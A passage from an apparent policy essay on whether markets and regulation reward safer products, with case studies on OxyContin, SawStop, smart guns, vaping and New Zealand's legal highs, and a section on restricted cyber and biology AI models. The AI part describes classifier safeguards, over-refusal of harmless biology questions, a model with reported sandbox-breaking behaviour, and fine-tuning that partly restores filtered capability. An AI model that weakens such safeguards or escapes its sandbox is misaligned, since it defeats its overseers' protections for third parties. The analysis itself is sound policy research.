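A review before sale is also most likely to hold back new and small companies. The FDA's full review of the riskiest medical devices is a uniform rule of this kind. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared approval times for the first device of each type with those for later ones. Her analysis covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

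The first device took 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer to be approved than later ones, which implies roughly 28 months for the first and 21 for a later device. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Companies therefore have some reason to let a competitor go first. Earlier studies of new drugs had found the opposite, with the first to arrive having an advantage in approval.

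Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how new the technology was. Delays came mainly from uncertainty about the review itself, such as what the application should contain and how the agency should judge it. Later applicants benefit once somebody has settled those questions.

Stern looked at nine types of medical device for which the FDA had issued formal guidance on applications and evaluation. Approval times for later devices fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*. The sample is small, and the FDA may have issued guidance when it had already learned enough to work faster. Still, the result suggests that regulators can help new products without giving them special treatment by publishing instructions that every applicant can read.

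Stern's figures cover only devices that reached the market. They omit companies that gave up during the review or never applied because they expected a long one, so they probably understate how much the review hinders new products. They also do not distinguish safer devices from more dangerous ones. A uniform review delays the first device of a type whether or not it is an improvement, and some delay may be worthwhile if the review catches a dangerous product.

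In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) compared established types of medical device for which the FDA had relaxed its rules with others for which it had not. After the change, companies developed more and better new technologies in the affected types, and more companies entered the market. The increase was largest among small companies and those with little experience of regulation, which fits the idea that a fixed burden falls most heavily on newcomers. However, the FDA had chosen device types it already knew well, so the result may not hold for a technology whose dangers are still unclear.

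Evaluators already know how to test a restricted version of a familiar AI model, so it resembles a later device in Stern's study, while a system built on new principles resembles the first device, even if it is safer. The exemption for "similarly safe" models in the EU's code of practice widens this difference. If the delay has the same cause as in Stern's study, regulators could reduce it by publishing tests for new kinds of system before anyone applies, but somebody would first have to devise those tests.

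### The pill that was harder to crush

All of these studies measure whether companies develop or sell a safer product, not what happens to total harm if some users reject it. The painkiller OxyContin is the best-known case. US deaths from prescription opioid overdoses nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. OxyContin was especially dangerous when people crushed the pills to swallow, inhale or inject them. In 2010 the FDA approved a version that is difficult to crush or dissolve. Penn LDI's *Opioid Epidemic*, an article from a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the new version replaced the old pill immediately.

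The new pill was a safer substitute in the sense used here, since it served patients who took it as prescribed and was harder to misuse. But people who had misused the old one could turn to heroin. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states to test whether they did. The new pill arrived in every state at once, but it should have had the largest effect in states where many people had misused the old one.

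Heroin deaths rose most in those states, starting immediately after the change. Alpert and colleagues found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell there relative to other states. They conclude that the new pill caused much of the rise in heroin deaths after 2010.

A safer product can raise total harm in this way if the alternative is dangerous enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old pill killed 10 of every 1,000 people who misused it each year, that the new one kills 2, and that heroin kills 30. If a fifth of these people move to heroin and the rest stay with the new pill, deaths fall from 10 to 7.6. If half move, deaths rise to 16. In general, total harm falls only if the share who move is less than

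(*H* − *h*)/(*K* − *h*)

Here *H* is the harm per user from the hazardous product, *h* from the substitute, and *K* from the alternative. In the example, the limit is 8/28, or about 29 percent.

The study is convincing about the direction of the effect because the timing and geography agree, but the size of the effect is less certain. States with a lot of OxyContin misuse may have differed in other ways that made heroin spread faster there, for example if dealers were already looking for customers in places with many opioid users. The comparison also measures how much more deaths rose in some states than in others, so estimating a national total requires further assumptions. Finally, the study covers only the years soon after the change. A pill that is harder to misuse may prevent some people from becoming addicted, and that benefit would take longer to appear.

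Drug researchers call it the balloon effect when pressure in one place makes a problem reappear in another. In an American Economic Association article, Alpert suggests that treating addiction might do more good than disrupting the supply of one drug.

A criminal who can no longer get a working attack from a restricted AI model may likewise turn to an open-weight model. The effect on total harm depends on how capable that model is. Heroin was deadlier than the pill it replaced, so *K* was greater than *H*. But if the open-weight model is less useful to criminals than the unrestricted one was, *K* is less than *H*, and restricting the leading model reduces harm even if every criminal switches. The reduction shrinks as the alternatives improve and disappears for any task that a freely available model already does as well.

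## Case histories of four safer products

A case history can show how a mechanism worked for one product, including who turned down a safer design, what they expected to lose by adopting it, and which rule or contract changed the outcome. It cannot show how often the mechanism works. Cases become famous through lawsuits and failed laws, and a manufacturer that quietly fits a safer part leaves no court record. Many of the people who tell these stories have a stake in them, including an inventor, both sides of the American gun debate and several advocates of vaping.

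### The table saw that stops at a touch

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, invented a safety system called SawStop. It runs an electrical signal through the blade. A finger touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers a brake that stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it down below the table.

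The brake reduces a maiming injury to a shallow cut. When staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) pushed a rubber probe, standing in for a finger, into a SawStop blade at one metre per second, the cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep, according to the Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Cuts less than 4 millimetres deep generally heal without complications. Table saw blades send about 30,000 Americans a year to emergency departments, and 11 to 15 percent of those injuries are amputations.

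This case is the closest of the four to neutral regulation, because no rule favoured or burdened the brake when Gass offered it to the big saw makers. He showed it to Ryobi in 2000, and Ryobi came close to licensing it in 2002 but never signed. According to Hackaday (2017), the draft licence gave SawStop 3 percent of the wholesale price of each saw that used the system, rising to 8 percent if the whole industry adopted it. None of the major makers had adopted the brake by October 2011, according to Judge Torruella (2011) in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.*

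Cost was one reason, though estimates of it varied. Gass told a jury that the brake would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. In Fine Woodworking's *SawStop inventor Steve Gass defends the latest table saw verdicts* (2011), he said it would add less than $100 to the cost of manufacturing a portable saw, and claimed that his opponents had put the figure for their own version at $55 in testimony. The Power Tool Institute, the makers' trade group, told the CPSC in 2012 that the increase would be between $100 and $800. Ryobi argued in court that a brake would also make a small saw larger and heavier. Gass conceded that the brake can fire by mistake in wet wood, and each firing uses up a $95 cartridge and usually a blade.

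Liability was the other reason, by Gass's account. In 2001 he demonstrated the brake to a group of lawyers who defend manufacturers. The next speaker, a lawyer for Black and Decker, presented an imaginary lawsuit involving SawStop. Gass took this to mean that once the industry adopted the brake, any saw without one could count as defective, because the brake would show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

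SawStop later sued about two dozen saw makers and related companies, alleging that they had agreed to boycott the brake and had corrupted the setting of safety standards. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the standards claim in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015). SawStop lost a further appeal in 2018, in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated*. The boycott remains an allegation, but each maker had enough reason to refuse the brake without any agreement.

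### Why the lawsuits did not change the market

The company was still sued after refusing the brake. In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179. The jury found him 35 percent at fault but awarded him $1.5 million, more than 8,000 times the price of the saw. The appeal court upheld the award in 2011. Massachusetts law allowed the jury to make its own judgment about the brake's cost and weight, and it made no difference that other makers were not using the design.

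Ryobi won a similar trial in Illinois in 2012. An appeal court overturned the verdict because Ryobi's lawyer had improperly accused Gass and the injured man's lawyer of a "joint venture" to force makers to take licences (Wheeler, 2014, *SawStop Table Saw Litigation*).

The CPSC's figures suggest how much liability would have led makers to fit the brake. It estimated that blade injuries in 2017 cost $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 each, of which 69 percent was pain and suffering. The average small saw accounts for $3,503 of such harm over its ten-year life, and the CPSC assumed that a brake would prevent 90 percent of it, or $3,153. The brake would cost between $338 and $1,210 per saw, including replacement parts and the loss to people deterred from buying by the higher price. If buyers paid nothing extra for safety, makers would therefore save money by fitting the brake once they expected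 to bear between 11 and 38 percent of the harm. They kept selling saws without it, so they probably expected to bear less.

(The CPSC's published net benefit for a mandatory rule, $1.28 to $2.32 billion a year, leaves out its own 10 percent deduction for injuries that the brake would miss. With the deduction, the range is about $1.1 to $2.1 billion.)

Buyers had a reason to pay extra for the brake, since most of the harm falls on whoever uses the saw. SawStop did find customers for its own saws with the brake, although its cheapest model cost $900 in 2023, while other small saws started at about $130. When the CPSC proposed a mandatory rule in 2017, only about 66 of the 437 comments supported it. Many opponents wanted the brake to be available, and some already owned a saw with one, but they wanted it to remain optional. However, the person using a saw doesn't always choose it. Osorio neither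 sold nor bought the saw that injured him, so his injury was an external harm.

Makers did adopt a cheaper safeguard. From 2010 the industry's voluntary standard required a new kind of blade guard, which users can take off. Emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. In the trade group's own sample of accidents, more than half of the people injured on saws that came with the new guard had removed it first. A one-year CPSC study found a much lower risk on saws that met the standard, but could not rule out that more careful people had bought them. A guard gets in the way of some cuts, while the brake costs money but does not interfere with ordinary work.

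### The inventor's patents and the failed rule

Gass and his partners asked the CPSC for a safety standard in 2003. UL, the organisation behind the voluntary standard, held votes in 2015 and 2016 on requiring a system like the brake, and both proposals failed. By then Bosch had developed a rival system, which pulled the blade down without destroying it and could fire twice on one $100 cartridge. SawStop complained that Bosch had infringed its patents, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing the saws, which took a safer substitute off the American market.

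The patents also weakened the case for a mandate. The CPSC's 2023 proposal would have required saws to limit a cut to 3.5 millimetres, using any technology, but critics doubted that companies could comply without SawStop's permission. Two CPSC commissioners, Feldman and Dziak, noted in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”* that SawStop had offered to give the public only one of its more than 100 patents, and only after the rule took effect. SawStop then sued Felder, whose competing system CPSC staff had cited as evidence that companies had a choice of technology. Companies quoted in ToolGuyd's *Companies allege SawStop refused to license safety tech* objected that SawStop based its royalty on the price of the whole saw instead of the brake.

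The CPSC announced in August 2025 that it would drop the proposal. Its chairman, Peter Feldman, said that rules that impose unnecessary costs or restrict choice and competition were no longer priorities, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*. The Federal Trade Commission had also recommended against the rule, and Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the National Consumers League protested. The withdrawal (Federal Register, 2025) took effect on 29 September, and any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal. Saws with the brake have been on sale in the United States since 2004, and buyers can still choose whether to pay for one.

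An AI developer has one advantage over Ryobi because it can usually restrict its own model without a licence from an inventor who is also suing the industry.

### The handgun that would have triggered a ban

A personalised handgun, or smart gun, fires only for its authorised user. It could save a child who finds it at home, which the owner has every reason to want, and protect strangers if a thief takes it. New Jersey passed a law in December 2002 to bring such guns to market. According to the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 101* (2019), the law would have barred manufacturers and dealers from selling any other kind of handgun in the state three years after smart guns went on retail sale. Sales to the police were exempt.

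A smart gun sale anywhere in the United States would start the countdown to the ban, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). A dealer in Ohio who stocked the first smart gun would have triggered a ban on nearly everything New Jersey dealers sold. The law was meant to reward the safer product, but it attached a large penalty to the first sale.

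Suppose a gun maker earns $5 million a year from ordinary handguns in New Jersey and expects to earn $1 million a year nationwide from a smart gun. Releasing the smart gun would bring in $3 million over three years and then put the $5 million a year at risk. The maker would do better not to release it, unless it expected most of its New Jersey customers to buy the smart gun instead. A new company that sold no ordinary guns would gain from the ban, but it would still need shops to stock its product, and those shops depend on sales of ordinary guns.

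Armatix was in roughly that position. Its iP1 pistol fired only when a matching wristwatch was nearby. By 2014 a smart gun was on sale in Europe, but no American shop stocked one, which MPR News attributed partly to the New Jersey law. In May that year, state senate majority leader Loretta Weinberg offered to change the law, according to NRA-ILA's *N.J. 'smart gun' law may be reversed* (2014).

New Jersey's attorney general then decided that the iP1 did not qualify as a personalised handgun, because anyone could fire it while the watch was in range, as NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, recounts. Selling the gun would therefore not have started the clock, despite widespread fears that it would. Sellers could not have known this in advance, and the uncertainty was enough to deter them.

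Governor Phil Murphy signed a replacement law in July 2019. FOX 29's *Murphy signs bill aimed at making smart guns available* reports that supporters of the new law said the old one had held up sales across the country. They had no reason to exaggerate the failure of a gun-control law, so their agreement with its opponents is some evidence that it did hold up sales. The replacement lets dealers keep selling ordinary handguns. A state commission sets performance standards and keeps a list of approved smart guns, and dealers must offer at least one gun from the list.

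The repeal is also a rough test of how much the old law mattered. If it had been the only obstacle, smart guns should have reached New Jersey's shops soon after 2019. The commission has since published its standards, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns*. But in August 2026 *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, by the gun-control organisation Giffords, still said the dealers' duty would begin when the commission listed its first gun. Other things must have held smart guns back as well. Buyers may have doubted that a gun with electronics would fire when they needed it.

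An AI rule could repeat the mistake by requiring every developer to use the best safeguard anyone has demonstrated. Companies that sell unrestricted models would then have a reason not to demonstrate one. The effect might be weaker than it was for guns, since a newcomer can sell an AI model over the internet rather than through shops that depend on the older product.

### Nicotine products and the exempt cigarette

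A smoker who switches from cigarettes to an e-cigarette or a nicotine pouch takes in far fewer of the toxic chemicals that burning tobacco produces. Most of the benefit goes to the buyer. More than 25 million Americans still smoke, according to the FDA, which attributes one in five deaths to smoking.

American law nevertheless makes it easier to sell the cigarette than the safer substitute. Tobacco products that were already on the market need no authorisation, while the maker of a new one must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* explains that the agency weighs the risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who do not use nicotine. The test doesn't single out the safer substitute, because it would also apply to a new cigarette, but existing cigarettes are exempt.

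Makers of e-cigarettes had to apply to the FDA for authorisation by September 2020, and the agency received millions of applications. Within a year it had refused most of those from small companies that made flavoured liquids, according to *FDA authorizes first menthol vapes* on Vaping360, a site that campaigns for vaping. The American Bazaar reports more than a million refusals of sweet and fruit flavours under President Biden. Njoy won approval for a device and three tobacco-flavoured refills in April 2022. It waited about four years for approval of its menthol products, the first authorised in any flavour other than tobacco, while cigarettes stayed on sale.

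A serious argument for the refusals is that flavours attract teenagers who would never have smoked. The population test weighs this harm against the benefit to smokers who switch. In an invented example, smoking shortens a person's life by ten years and vaping shortens it by one. Each smoker who switches gains nine years, and each non-smoker who starts vaping loses one, so the product does more good than harm if fewer than nine non-smokers start for every smoker who switches. If one in ten of those new vapers goes on to smoke, their average loss rises to 1.9 years and the limit falls to just under five. A regulator that considered only buyers who already smoked would miss the harm to non-smokers.

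The American Bazaar reports that the FDA's wider crackdown has received credit for a fall in teenage vaping. That doesn't show that rejecting applications caused the fall, because the crackdown included other measures and the minimum age for buying tobacco had also risen from 18 to 21. In April 2025 the Supreme Court held that the FDA had acted properly in rejecting applications from two makers of bottled vaping liquids. According to Vaping360's *FDA continues war on vaping, now with Fifth Circuit help*, the Court sent back one question about whether it mattered that the agency had ignored the companies' marketing plans.

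The agency has since authorised more products, more quickly. In September 2025 it began a pilot scheme for nicotine pouches, and by December it had authorised six from Helix Innovations "in record time", according to NACS's *FDA Authorizes Marketing of Six Nicotine Pouches* (2025). In May 2026 it authorised four products from Glas, including the first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes. The FDA relied on a feature that restricts access to the device, and it expects this feature to keep young people from using the product. National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes Glas Flavored ENDS Products, Opening an Age-Gating Pathway for Flavors* (2026) predicts that other companies will follow that route.

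In July the FDA let the makers of 20 Zyn pouches advertise that switching from cigarettes lowers the risk of several diseases, according to CStore Decisions' *FDA authorizes three new vape products*. The FDA also authorised the JUUL2 e-cigarette in 2026. Its letter requires the company to test every batch for nicotine, acidity and contaminants before sale.

The Glas decision shows that a demanding review can produce a safer design when the applicant knows what would satisfy the reviewer. But the applicant must pay for the evidence and survive the wait, which favours large firms and those with other income. An AI review that exempted models already on sale would have the same bias, though it would be easier to defend if, like the FDA's test, it counted harm to people who don't use the product.

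### New Zealand's legal market without products

By 2013 New Zealand had between 200 and 300 unregulated psychoactive substances, most sold as "legal highs". Users bear most of the harm from these drugs. When a government bans them one at a time, chemists can sell a slightly different molecule the next month. The New Zealand Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2013) instead let a company sell a recreational drug once it had shown that the product posed only a low risk. A manufacturer with an approved product would have had a legal market almost to itself.

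The law came into force on 18 July 2013. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Health, some existing products received interim approval while the regulator was being set up. Shops therefore went on selling drugs that nobody had yet shown to be low-risk. On 8 May 2014 an amendment cancelled every interim approval and licence, recalled the products and suspended the processing of applications. It also barred the regulator's expert committee from considering animal tests when deciding whether a product was safe enough to approve.

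Campaigners had objected to making animals suffer for recreational drugs, and the government agreed. In Scoop's *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act passed*, the minister, Tony Ryall, calls animal testing necessary for products such as medicines but unjustified for this market. The committee could still use animal evidence to ban a product, as the New Zealand Law Society's *Legal high act failing to meet objectives* explains, so animal data could only hurt an application.

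That left almost no way to prove a drug safe. NZ Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation* reports that Stewart Jessamine, the health official responsible for the regulator, said nobody could get a product approved without animal testing at that point. In April 2024 the New Zealand Ministry of Health still published instructions for applicants, next to a note that it had approved no products and received no applications. NZAVS, which campaigned for the limit on animal testing, says in *Testing Legal Highs on Animals Banned in NZ* (2013) that it later helped defeat an attempt to reverse the limit.

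The cost of proof explains only part of this. Applying is worthwhile if the chance of approval times the profit from an approved product exceeds the cost of the evidence. With trials costing $2 million and a profit of $10 million, a company would apply if it put its chance of approval above 20 percent. If the regulator puts the chance at about zero, no company will apply, however cheap the trials or large the market. The interim sellers had also just lost their income, and the suspension of applications may have persuaded some that the government had changed its mind. All of these changes came in the same amendment, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

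Demand for drugs did not go away. The Law Society's article reports that some substances available since the law took effect are riskier and more widespread than before. The law may not have caused this, because dangerous synthetic drugs have also spread in countries without such a law. But the law failed to supply the low-risk alternative that was supposed to draw people away from dangerous drugs.

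For AI, the warning is about rules that require proof of safety before anyone can lawfully produce that proof. To show that a biological design tool would not help someone make a pathogen, a developer might need to build and test what the tool proposes, which is dangerous and in many places illegal. If a regulator accepted no weaker evidence, it would approve nothing, and users would keep using what was already available.

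### Four conditions compared

The brake met more of the conditions in the table than any other product here, but the big saw makers refused it because they expected to lose by adopting it. New Zealand's drug makers, by contrast, stood to gain from a safer product but had no way to prove that it was safe.

| Case | Do buyers gain from the safety? | Is the rule neutral in effect? | Do incumbents gain from adoption? | Can a company prove safety at reasonable cost? |
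|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table saws | Yes, though many will not pay for it | Yes; the proposed mandate never took effect | No; they face royalties, redesign and claims over older saws | Yes, with a probe and a measurement |
| Personalised handguns | Partly; the safety also protects strangers | No under the 2002 law, which penalised the first sale | No; they would have lost ordinary sales in New Jersey | Unclear; the best-known candidate failed the legal definition |
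| Nicotine products | Yes for smokers, no for young people who would not have smoked | No; existing cigarettes skip the review | Partly; authorised sellers face few legal rivals but may lose cigarette sales | Mostly for large companies |
| New Zealand's psychoactive drugs | Yes | No; in practice nothing could pass | Yes, if they could win approval | No, without animal evidence |

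## Restricted AI models for cyber and biology work

The big saw makers refused a safer design that somebody else had invented, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a restricted version of their most capable model. They put that version on general sale and kept a fuller one for customers they have vetted. No law required a separate restricted version when they started, so these products are the most direct evidence of what AI developers do when regulation is roughly neutral.

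### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. These organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic announced the programme's expansion, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026).

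On 9 June Anthropic put a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic updated both to version 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November.

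Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of hazardous work. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names Opus 4.8 as the replacement for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests. Judging by the experiments on refusals described earlier, a weaker answer should annoy customers less than a refusal.

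Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that, since that version, customers can use Fable to find flaws in software, but not to write attacks that exploit them or to test a network by breaking into it. These restrictions are very close to those of the hypothetical model used as an example so far.

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version handles defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocks it from creating attacks. According to Fortune (2026), a small group of "alpha testers" has full access. The group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

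| Product | Who can use it | Cybersecurity work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Paying customers generally | A weaker model handles attack-writing and break-in tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Fewer blocks, depending on the level of access |
| Claude Security | Business customers, without special vetting | Mythos scans their code and suggests repairs |
| GPT-6 Astra, public version | OpenAI's customers generally | Defensive tasks only |
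| GPT-6 Astra, full version | A small group chosen by OpenAI | Full capabilities |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes, down from $10 and $50 in June. Since the prices are the same, and many customers buy Fable because they don't qualify for Mythos, sales of Fable can't show how much buyers would pay to protect strangers.

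To be vetted, customers must complete paperwork and give up their anonymity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to applicants on any paid plan, including individual ones, and has had three levels of access since October. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the program to the identity checks that American banks must carry out on new customers, and points out that the law made banks responsible for what criminals did with their accounts. Knowing who its riskiest customers are may also help a developer defend itself in court.

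By default, Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Businesses objected, much as the users in Zou's survey objected to human review. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, in which the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, software monitors it there, and the customer's staff normally do any human review. By November, Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe were among the companies testing it. Anthropic has thus spent money to make a safeguard that protects third parties less objectionable to its customers.

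### What the safeguards cost users

Fable's first classifiers blocked a lot of harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that they affected under 5 percent of sessions, but they affected biologists and doctors much more often. In a small test in June, seconds0 put 120 ordinary academic questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including every question on high-school biology and 73 percent of those on virology, but none on mathematics or philosophy. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall rate of 36 percent depends on the mix of subjects, so the test mainly shows that the classifier reacted to the topic of biology rather than to danger.

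Anthropic reduced these errors quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85 percent in August but kept virology and toxicology restricted. In September the company reported about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for programmers. Fable 5.2 further reduced cybersecurity blocks by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. If the two cybersecurity figures measure the same thing, about 16 percent of the original cybersecurity blocks remain (0.4 × 0.4).

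Anthropic measured all of these reductions itself, and the claim that Fable 5.2's looser safeguards are as robust as before is also its own. Outside organisations did test Fable 5.1's safeguards and, like Anthropic, found no way around them of critical severity. Commercial pressure favours looser classifiers, because customers complain about false alarms, while the people a missed attack would hurt have no contact with the developer. But Anthropic says in the system card (safety report) for Fable 5.1 that it accepted some blocking of harmless work for a wider safety margin, so this pressure has not removed all caution.

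Fable and Mythos are identical except for their safeguards, so their benchmark scores show roughly how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, so the safeguards lowered the score by about 5 points. Fable 5 had scored 42.0 percent three months earlier. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was therefore nearly three times as large as the reduction from the safeguards, though some of that improvement came from loosening them. On a benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.1 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 75.3 percent, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

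These tests cover general programming and science, so they understate how much value specialists lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a blocked answer is worth a third less to the user than a full one. If Fable's classifiers block 3 percent of a programmer's requests, the alignment tax is 1 percent of the product's value. If they block 60 percent of a network tester's requests, the tax is 20 percent.

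The benefit of the safeguards is harder to measure. In a test on 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives no comparable score for Fable with its safeguards on. A buyer or insurer can therefore roughly estimate how much usefulness the restrictions remove, but not how much they reduce the model's hacking ability.

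### Training models without hazardous biology

Users of an open-weight model could remove a classifier, so the developer has to leave the hazardous knowledge out of the model. The leading experiment on doing so is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. To filter the text, they used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that needed a closer check, then a classifier to select which of those to discard. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training.

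The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filter also made the knowledge hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. However, the models could still use hazardous information supplied in the conversation, so a filtered model connected to a search engine is less safe than one without.

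It is less clear how much filtering harms users whose work is close to the hazardous topics. "Unrelated subjects" does not include the virology that a vaccine developer needs, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from what remains. Anthropic ran its own filtering experiment in 2025 and got a weaker result. The filter removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on hazardous questions, again without noticeably reducing its performance on other subjects.

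Commercial developers have some reason to filter training data when they want to release open weights, since they cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI filtered hazardous material about biology and chemistry from the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. The filtering cost little, and no customer had to fill in a form. A developer might adopt a safeguard like this, which most buyers never notice, even if the reward were small.

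Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers, led by the non-profit Arc Institute, trained it on genomes from across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model performs poorly on the excluded viruses. This makes it much less useful to scientists who study human viruses. It remains useful on other genomes, for example in predicting which mutations in a human gene cause disease.

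The exclusion is also less durable than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* appears to be. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that a modest amount of further training restored some of Evo 2's ability to model such viruses. On one test of predicting how a virus might escape immunity, the retrained model was only slightly better than chance, so the safeguard still made misuse harder. One possible reason for the difference in durability is that Evo 2 had learned general patterns of genomes that also apply to viruses, whereas facts about weapons are harder to infer from ordinary text.

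Evo 2 and *Deep Ignorance* came from non-profit or public researchers, so they are evidence that filtering can work, but not that the market rewards it. Anthropic has since limited a capability in commercial models during training, but in a different field. It held back gains in some skills needed to build better AI systems, such as speeding up programs that run on AI chips. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform about as well as Opus 5.5 on such work, and Anthropic says the change did not affect related abilities such as programming.

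### An AI system that does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to build what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would have no goals of its own and would not carry out tasks in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes the design. One part proposes explanations of the data it has seen, and another uses those explanations to answer questions with probabilities.

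In the invented example, a hospital could ask such a system how likely it is that a criminal could break into its patient records through a particular flaw, but hospital staff would have to fix the flaw themselves. Such a system could also check ordinary AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

LawZero started with about $30 million from philanthropists, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. It had no paying customers and no investors expecting a return. This fits the climate model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which researchers avoid the less advanced technology. Buyers are also paying for the opposite feature, autonomy. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand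 subordinate agents.

However, LawZero's funding is weaker evidence of low demand than it looks. Bengio chose a non-profit partly to protect the work from commercial pressure, so the lack of investors reflects his choice as well as their judgment. LawZero also has not had a finished product to sell. Demand may be higher for the checking system than for the question-answerer, since AI companies already pay for software that monitors their agents.

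Claude Security is a more commercial example of a narrow tool. Business customers can have Mythos 5.2 examine their code without passing the vetting that direct access requires. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but never use the model itself. The tool improves as the leading model does, an advantage that a system built on new principles would lack. However, Anthropic has to keep the hazardous model running to offer the tool.

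### Why the companies restrict their models

In the first example of the switching condition, the restricted model earned 92 and cost 5 to develop, and the developer had no reason to build it. If the developer has already ruled out selling the unrestricted model to everyone, though, and would otherwise sell it only to a few vetted customers for a profit of 10, a restricted model for general sale would earn 92 − 10 − 5 = 77 more than the vetted sales, before liability. Something other than ordinary demand has to rule out the general sale of the unrestricted model, but ordinary demand then pays for developing the restricted one.

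That comparison matches what Anthropic did. It first held Mythos Preview back, then opened the mass market with Fable. Much therefore depends on why the company held the model back, and some of the possible reasons are likely to last longer than others.

Sales to vetted customers give developers a limited incentive to build restricted models. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new head of sales. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders, and the company has promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to customers such as local governments and community banks. A private subsidy like this is compatible with neutral regulation. It may also win OpenAI long-term customers, and it costs the company less than $1 billion if the figure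 is based on list prices.

Those sales reward a developer for having a trusted way to sell the hazardous capability, but they do not by themselves reward restricting the public version. Defenders have pushed for fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's staged release of Astra frustrated users enough that chief executive Sam Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

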